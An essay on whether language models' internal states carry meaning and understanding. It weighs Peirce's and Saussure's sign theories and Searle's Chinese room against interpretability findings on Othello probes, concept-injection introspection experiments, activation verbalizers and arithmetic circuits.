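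In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games in which a program had picked legal moves at random. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4 or D6. The model never received the rules, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this result. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent on games the model had not seen.

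They then trained probes to read from the model's states whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, only slightly fewer than on an untrained network. Probes containing a small neural network got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

Next they changed the states to alter the probe's output for one square. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on C3, a white disc on D3 and nothing on E3. Black can play E3 because that traps the white disc. If D3 were black, E3 would trap nothing in that row, but D6 could become legal if White held D4 and D5. Changing D3 from white to black in the model's states should therefore make the model drop E3 from its predicted legal moves and add D6, as long as no other line of discs affects those moves.

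Li and colleagues tested 1,000 changes of this kind. They compared the model's highest-rated moves with the legal moves on the altered board and counted those that were wrong or missing. They found an average of 0.12 errors after changing the states, compared with 2.68 without the change. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the altered board, the averages were 0.06 with the change and 2.59 without it.

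The comparison was with no change, not with an equally large random change. This matters less than usual because a random change could easily make the model choose illegal moves, but is very unlikely to make it choose almost exactly the moves that are legal on one particular altered board.

The simple probes had failed because the researchers had trained them on the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained simple probes to sort the discs into "mine" and "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. Accuracy rose from at most 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. These categories suit the task because the same rule then applies on every turn. A person looking at the board would naturally label a disc "black", but "mine" predicts the model's behaviour better. Nanda and colleagues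 could also change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the state in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. They take the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

They also found that from about the middle of a game, the model often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it must sometimes use a shortcut. Changing the board still worked in these later positions, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the model apparently uses the board alongside other methods.

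### What later Othello studies added

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) extended the interventions to variants of the rules. For one variant, directions found under the ordinary rules steered the model about as accurately as directions found for the variant, although the two sets were only moderately similar. According to the paper, changing every layer may alter more than intended.

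*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) makes a related criticism of the original experiment. Li and colleagues changed several layers, but only at the last move in the list, so the states at earlier moves still carried information about the real game. When they changed a single layer, the next layer could restore the disc's original colour, so they had to repeat the change in later layers.

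On the broad reading of Peirce, the Othello model is a promising candidate for having signs of its own. A state stands for a disc's position, and the later layers respond by choosing moves that would be legal if the disc were there. This response serves the purpose training selected it for. It can also be mistaken, since the researchers led the model to choose moves for a board that did not exist. The unreachable boards are especially useful evidence because no list of legal moves leads to them, so the later layers were responding to the state as a board position and not merely as shorthand for a familiar list.

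Harding describes later layers as "interpreting" a state, but means only that every simple probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers gives the same reading. An interpretant in Peirce's sense should also depend on whether the sign is still connected with its object. The layer that restored a disc's colour may have recalculated the square from the same list of moves without detecting a broken connection. The experiments therefore establish that the model uses its states and that those states can be wrong, but leave open whether the stricter requirement is met. On the narrow reading, they do not establish a sign at all, because they give no evidence that the model has a mind.

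### Asking a model about its own states

The Othello model can only output moves, but researchers can ask a chatbot what it notices about its own states. A fluent answer is weak evidence that it reads those states, because chatbots learn from text in which people describe their thoughts. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore put a known pattern into the states of Anthropic's Claude models, a method called concept injection, and checked whether their answers depended on it.

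To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, saved its state just before the answer, and subtracted the average of its states for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so in half of the trials. In each trial, Lindsey asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In the injection trials, Lindsey added the pattern to one layer while the model read the question and answered it.

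At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. To succeed, it had to name the right concept and report the injection before mentioning the word. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models reported none. Zero in 100 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent, still far below the 20 percent success rate.

Lindsey also checked whether injections just make the model more likely to say yes. They did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then they led to reports in only 9 of 100 trials. But the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

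Lindsey requires a model's report on its own state to be accurate, to depend on that state, and not to come from the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in the state before it says so. Suppose an injection pushes a model to say "love", and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word. The sentence is accurate, but the model may not have represented anything about its own thinking before producing the word. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that Claude meets this last requirement, and so does *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026).

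This requirement matters most for the narrow reading because it concerns whether something in the model registers the state as a thought about love. Even direct evidence that the model meets it would not settle whether the model has a mind. The broad reading doesn't require self-description. A driver can take a red light as a signal to stop without being able to describe what is happening in the eye. When Claude reports a thought about bread, the object of the report is Claude's internal state, while the object of that state, if it has one, is bread. A correct report shows that the model can produce a sign of its own state, which is different from using that state as a sign of bread.

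Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to showing a model using a state as a sign. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the internal pattern for "bread" before the word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word did not have a similar effect.

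Claude's answer therefore depended on an earlier state that normally carries information about what it was going to say, and a false state misled Claude. On the broad reading, the answer could be an interpretant of that state, since it serves a purpose and can be wrong. The evidence would be stronger if Claude disregarded the state after learning that someone had tampered with it, but Lindsey did not test this. An experiment may also confirm only a small part of a self-report. The injection explains why Claude accepted the word, but the made-up reason Claude gave could have come from its training on human text.

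### Noticing a disturbance without reading it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models. At its best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of usable answers, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7 percent. Neither model gave a false alarm, but only 30 of Qwen's trials and 50 of Llama's had no injection. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9 percent of the time for Qwen and 12.9 percent for Llama.

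Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three quarters of those answers were "apple". If it had been reading the injected pattern imperfectly, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is, and that the injection helps them guess by making the right word a more likely output. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, which holds that people notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an account of it.

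If they are right, the model detects an injected "bread" pattern only as a disturbance. On the broad reading, its report may be an interpretant of that disturbance, but not of the pattern as a sign of bread. On either reading, the report doesn't support the claim that the model reads the meaning of its states.

Large injections also have side effects. In 29 percent of its coherent answers at one strong setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect at that setting. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

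In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models could distinguish an injection from other oddities. In some trials, they left the states unaltered and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain word. Models that had done well on a version of Lindsey's test often reported these prompts as injections. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. The researchers point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a state got too large, and would detect many injections without representing the state as anything. They do not conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

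Models can also give correct answers about their states by guessing from the text. In an earlier type of experiment, researchers sorted a model's states into two groups and gave the model example sentences labelled by group. The model could then often predict the label for a new sentence. Singh and colleagues matched its accuracy with a probe that used only the model's starting numbers for the words, before any layer had processed them. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

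Some evidence suggests that models can recover more about an injected concept than their answers usually reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a smaller Qwen model, which normally denied noticing anything. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percent. The information recovered about which of nine concepts they had injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of the about 3.2 bits needed to identify nine equally common concepts perfectly. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have made the right concept more probable without the model recognising it.

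Training also affects what a model reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection depends largely on the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Whether a model reports or denies noticing an injection may therefore reflect what it learned to say during training.

A model's internal states can contain information that the model fails to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues gave the open model OLMo nine numbered sentences, disturbed its states at one of them, and asked which sentence it was. Early in training, a simple probe found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were at the chance level of 11.1 percent. By the end of basic training, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. When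 the disturbance was in a different layer, the model was right only 37.7 percent of the time. A probe could partly locate the disturbance even in a network with random weights. The location is therefore easy to recover, and a model could answer correctly without any general ability to inspect its internal states.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) examined a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. A probe could still read the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and the researchers could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model may have used the state as a sign in the broad sense without being able to report it, so its failure to report the state isn't evidence against the broad reading. Correctly reporting an injection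 isn't evidence for the narrow reading either.

### Models that put states into words

Instead of asking a model about its states, researchers can train a second model to describe them. The method in *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's states. Natural language autoencoders, in which one copy describes a state and another rebuilds it from the description, go further and need no prepared questions. If D is the describing model and R is the rebuilding model, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives the score that training maximises for a state h as

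cos(R(D(h)), h)

The score is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt state and the original, so it doesn't measure whether the description is true. Suppose the describing model writes "a wedding" whenever the state concerns a bridge, and the rebuilding model learns to turn "a wedding" back into that state. The score would be high even though every description would be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state and still explain it wrongly.

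The first round of training on ordinary summaries makes such a private code less likely, but it doesn't remove the problem. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of false claims about the text in these descriptions does not fall as training continues.

Even a true description of a state may not come from that state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of states added nothing to what the describing model could get from the original text. Researchers can reduce this problem by looking for descriptions that contain something the text never says. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The describing model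 could not have copied the word from the nearby text, although it might have guessed it from the hints.

A describing model is often a copy of the one it describes, so it can look like the system's own interpreter. Being a copy may help, since *Activation Oracles* mentions a study in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could. But *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the evidence that models have special access to themselves is mixed. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did. In another study, models' judgements of grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The describing model also doesn't have to be a copy, since *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a single one for the states of several different models.

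A more direct check is to switch the describer off. The model under study produces the same output as before, because none of its layers received the description. The describer is therefore another outside observer, even if a well-informed one. On the broad reading, its description might be an interpretant, but it would belong to the describer, not to the model under study. On the narrow reading, there is no interpretant until a person reads the description. Training also rewards the describer for rebuilding the state, so it penalizes an error about bridges only if the error makes the rebuilding worse.

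Engineers could connect the two models so that the original model receives the describer's sentences. Suppose the describer writes that the original model is treating a bridge closure as real. The original model checks this sentence against a report that the closure comes from a novel, and changes its route. Switching the describer off would then change what the combined system does. Researchers could also feed the system a wrong description, and whether the original model's state now had an interpreter would depend on how the system handled it.

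## Whether meaningful states amount to understanding

Even if some cells in a frog's brain represent flies, the frog may not know anything else about flies, such as that they lay eggs. A state can therefore have meaning in a system that understands almost nothing about what the state represents. An argument that the system understands needs a further premise, for example that the system can connect the state with other things it knows and use the state in unfamiliar situations.

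The reverse inference, from understanding something to having a feature for it, also needs an extra premise: that understanding a thing requires a state that stands for it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a climate model in which no variable stands for a jet stream, although jet streams emerge from its calculations. Nobody credits the climate model with understanding, but it shows that a system can simulate something without having a separate state for it. A language model might likewise understand bridges even if researchers never found a feature for bridges.

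Peirce's terms make the gap between meaning and understanding easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interpretant as the understanding people have of the relation between a sign and its object. Understanding that relation is much less than understanding the object. A swimmer who sees a red flag and stays on the beach has interpreted the flag correctly, but may not know what a rip current is.

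### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) challenged the claim that a computer could understand stories just by running the right program. His main example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Schank's programs could answer questions the story left open, such as whether the man ate the hamburger, by drawing on stored information about restaurants.

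Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. English instructions tell him which characters to hand back, going only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script (the background information), a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands. The instructions are so good that, from outside, his Chinese answers look as good as a native speaker's and as good as his English ones, yet he doesn't know that the Chinese story is about a hamburger. He concludes that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding, because he is running one and understands none of the Chinese.

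Searle accepts that a machine can think. He counts the brain as one that does, and he allows that other materials might have the same causal powers.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the instructions and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

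This answer assumes that a person understands whatever a process inside them understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's objection that parts of a person's brain may solve equations that allow the person to catch a cricket ball, though the person could not solve them. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy calls the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll, and holds that Jekyll could understand Chinese, if certain other conditions were met, even though Hyde does not. David Cole adds that if people asked the room in Chinese where it lived or what it had for breakfast, the answers would not be Searle's own.

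Searle's ignorance of Chinese is therefore weak evidence about whether the system understands it. But the systems reply only removes an argument against understanding. Anyone who claims that the system does understand still has to give a reason, and fluent answers can't be that reason, because the dispute is about whether they are enough.

Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered that he could do the robot's computing himself. The camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese characters, some of the characters he handed back would move the arms, and he would know none of this. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had ruled out only one kind of connection with the world, the kind that runs through a man in the robot's head.

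The robot reply is more convincing about reference than about understanding. If training selected one of the robot's states because it tracked hamburgers, the state could refer to hamburgers even if the man doing the computing didn't know it. Whether the robot understood hamburgers would depend on what else it could do with that state.

### Peirce on machines that reason

Searle's argument depends on separating syntax, which he takes to be rules that deal only with the shapes of symbols, from semantics, which is their meaning. (Rapaport's broader use of "syntax" was an attempt to close this gap.) *Peirce and Formalization of Thought* compares Searle with Peirce, who did not divide the two in this way. On its reading, Peirce recognised no symbols without meaning, and he thought that even a logical proof involves observing a diagram or model. He ranked kinds of reasoning instead, which he illustrated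 with a bag of beans:

- Deduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction: these beans are from this bag, and they are white, so all the beans in the bag are white.
- Hypothesis, also called abduction: all the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white, so these beans are from the bag.

Peirce ranked hypothesis above deduction and induction because it can introduce an idea that the data do not contain. *Peirce and Formalization of Thought* argues that computers can only deduce, since everything they do reduces to fixed logical operations, and that they merely simulate induction and hypothesis.

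In *Logical Machines* (1887), Peirce describes devices by William Stanley Jevons and Allan Marquand that worked out what follows from a set of premises. He says they work on a simple principle. If an event A in the machine forces an event B, and B forces C, then A forces C, although nobody built that link separately. In this sense, he calls every machine a reasoning machine.

But Peirce thought that every machine lacks initiative and open-ended capacity. A machine cannot find its own problems or choose between different ways of proceeding. His example is the mathematician Karl von Staudt's proof about ten lines in a plane, which starts from a few simple premises but takes 70 or 80 steps. Peirce asked how a machine could ever find its way through "such a labyrinth as that". He did not regard the lack of initiative as a defect, since people want a machine to do their business and not its own.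 As for capacity, the machines of his day could handle only four letters, whereas a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can always go further.

AI systems can now find proofs far longer than von Staudt's. A proof is a deduction, but finding one is a different task from checking one, because the premises don't indicate which constructions to try. A system searching for a proof has to try ideas that the premises don't contain, which is close to what Peirce valued in hypothesis. Its success therefore doesn't clearly show that computers only deduce.

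Computers can therefore do more than deduce, even though each step in a chip may follow a fixed rule. People likewise form hypotheses, although a single nerve cell doesn't.

Peirce's point about initiative is stronger. A system that searches for a proof chooses between procedures, but someone usually has to give it the problem. As for capacity, a model that can write notes and run programs can use them as a person uses pencil and paper.

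Peirce sets a stricter standard in *Reasoning and Instinct*, an undated manuscript. He says that refusing to call a machine a reasoner merely because it is not conscious would "fritter away wealth", by which he means wasting a useful word. But he does require self-criticism. A person who applies a rule of arithmetic without knowing the reason for it goes hopelessly wrong if the rule doesn't fit the case, whereas someone who is reasoning is ready to re-examine the method. To count as a reasoner, a machine would have to be able to correct a defect in its own way of working.

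Peirce accepted that self-criticism could be incomplete, and he saw some of it in the palm-swifts of Jamaica, which stopped nesting in palms after one of their favourite trees blew down. A model that abandons a failed line of proof and tries another, which Jevons's machine could not do, seems to show at least as much self-criticism as the birds did.

### Three grades of clearness

Reasoning well with an idea is evidence of understanding it, but Peirce also had a more direct way to assess how well someone grasps it. His 1878 article *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (included in his collected essays, 1923) distinguishes three grades of clearness: familiarity, definition and a grasp of practical consequences. One of his examples is hardness.

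People are familiar with hardness if they readily call diamonds hard and pillows soft. They can define it if they can explain that a harder material resists scratching by a softer one. To reach the highest grade, they have to know what practical difference a thing's hardness would make. A stone harder than glass will scratch a window if dragged across it, and a splinter of glass will not scratch the stone. Peirce held that the whole idea of hardness consists of conceivable effects like these.

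Familiarity with a word and the ability to define it are poor tests of a chatbot's understanding, because its training text contains many descriptions of diamonds as hard and many dictionary entries. Practical consequences make a better test, provided the case is new. Suppose someone tells a model that a grey stone scratches a green one and the green one scratches a red one, then asks which to use for a surface that the green stone will rub against. The model should choose grey. If the person then says that the "scratch" on the green stone wiped off with a cloth, the model should withdraw its choice, because the mark was probably powder from the grey stone, which would make grey the softer of the two.

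A model could fail this test even if one of its features responded reliably to hard materials and referred to their hardness. It could also pass without any such feature, if it worked out the answer from what it had learned about scratches and powder. The test doesn't require the model to handle a stone, since the effects Peirce describes only have to be conceivable. One correct answer would not establish much, so a tester would need many cases that differ in more than their wording.

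### Three kinds of understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz look for understanding in a model's mechanisms instead of its answers. They assume that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. On that basis, they distinguish conceptual, state-of-the-world and principled understanding.

Conceptual understanding depends on features and connects the different ways one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature and can misapply it, as people can misapply a concept. It is good evidence of use but weaker evidence of misapplication,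 because the researchers caused the error.

State-of-the-world understanding connects features to form facts. It depends mainly on the part of each layer that processes each token's numbers separately. In a simplified example, this part combines the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one, and a weight learned in training stores the fact by strengthening a feature for "in San Francisco" in response. The Othello model does something more demanding, because it updates its record of the board as the game changes. In a version trained on championship games, the predicted move also depended on squares that didn't affect whether the move was legal, so the model was taking more of the position into account.

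Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them. It depends on circuits, groups of components that together carry out a reusable calculation. The clearest example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because the sum is 126 and the count starts again at 113. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through that data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

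The researchers found that the network had learned to turn each number into an angle:

angle(a) = 360° × a ÷ 113

So 55 becomes about 175.2° and 71 becomes about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, and 41.4° is the angle for 13. The network adds the angles with a formula from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 have almost the same cosine as 13, so the network repeats the calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

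Nobody gave the network this method, and it works for sums that were not in the training data. By Peirce's ranking, training was an induction, since it went from some of the sums to all of them. But if this is understanding, it is very narrow, because the finished circuit cannot revise itself and the network cannot use addition for anything else, such as working out when a shift will end.

Large models seldom rely on a single circuit. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses one mechanism to estimate that the answer is near 92, another to find that it ends in 95, and another to find that its last digit is 5. These mechanisms support each other, but parallel mechanisms can also compete. Researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, yet models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". Other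 mechanisms, which respond to plausibility, had outweighed the logical one.

Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another. They admit that people use shortcuts too, but add that people can override them in favour of a simpler, more general explanation. A researcher who finds a circuit for some principle therefore still has to show that the model relied on it for a particular answer. Whether the model used the rule for a given sum usually has a single answer, even though the broader question of whether it understands arithmetic may not.

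### What understanding could mean for a Saussurean

Saussure's theory is about what a language is, and it is compatible with two accounts of what it takes to understand one. On the first, understanding a word means being able to use it according to its value. An English speaker shows this by asking for "mutton" rather than "sheep" at dinner, or by choosing between "fear" and "dread". By this standard, current chatbots understand English words very well.

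On the second account, understanding a language means belonging to the community that keeps it in use. Members follow the usage of others, but their own usage also helps determine the value of words, and they can accept or reject a new expression. It is hard to say whether a chatbot belongs in this sense. People may pick up a phrase from it, but that isn't enough to make it a member, because they can also pick one up from a misprinted notice.

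Requiring membership in a language's community is too strict a test for understanding. A scholar who reads Old Slavic fluently understands it, although the community that once sustained it is gone. A Saussurean does better to treat understanding as competence in a language and to appeal to the community to explain why the language exists. A model could then understand English without being one of the speakers on whom English depends. But Saussure's signs are mental, so a strict Saussurean would still want a reason to think that the model's competence involves a concept and a sound-image, or something mental that plays the same role.

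### Whether understanding requires experience

Many people think all of this leaves out what matters most, the experience of understanding. Hearing a sentence in a familiar language feels different from hearing one in an unknown language, and the Chinese room argument gets much of its force from that difference. Searle knows from his own experience that the characters mean nothing to him. In 2010 he restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support this version. The philosopher Terry Horgan agrees with the later Searle that a state is genuinely about something only if there are experiences that are about things in their own right. Harnad argues that even a robot whose symbols were tied to the world would lack the feeling of understanding.

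Defenders of this view need not claim that anyone can detect the feeling from outside. If a person behaved exactly as though in pain but felt nothing, most people would deny that the person was in pain. Understanding may also require a feeling, whatever the behaviour.

The comparison is also open to doubt. In the encyclopedia's example, someone hears "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and correctly answers 12, while having the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. This person seems to have understood the question asked, and the experience seems irrelevant. The feeling of understanding can also accompany a mistake. A listener who hears "I saw her duck under the table" and pictures a woman crouching, when the speaker meant a pet duck, feels no less certain. So the feeling is not sufficient for understanding. It could still be necessary, since neither example shows that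 a being with no experience at all could understand.

Requiring experience would change Peirce's and Saussure's theories in different ways. Saussure already requires both halves of a sign to be mental, and his example, silently reciting a poem, is something people experience. The new requirement would narrow "mental" to "conscious", which would exclude any model that has the right relations among its states but feels nothing.

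Peirce's narrow reading would have an explanation for why only a mind can interpret a sign, but his broad reading would lose much of its point, because bees, looms and language models would no longer count as interpreting signs just by having a process of the right form. Peirce's remark about frittering away a useful word suggests he would have resisted this, at least for reasoning.

Experience would not replace the other requirements in either theory. A vivid experience of understanding "bridge" does not determine whether the word refers to bridges or to crossings, or give the word its place among "tunnel", "river" and "ferry". Someone who accepts the premise would therefore still need every earlier check, as well as evidence that the model has experiences. The self-report experiments with Claude and other models cannot provide that evidence, because a model could detect a change in its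 own states and report it correctly without feeling anything.
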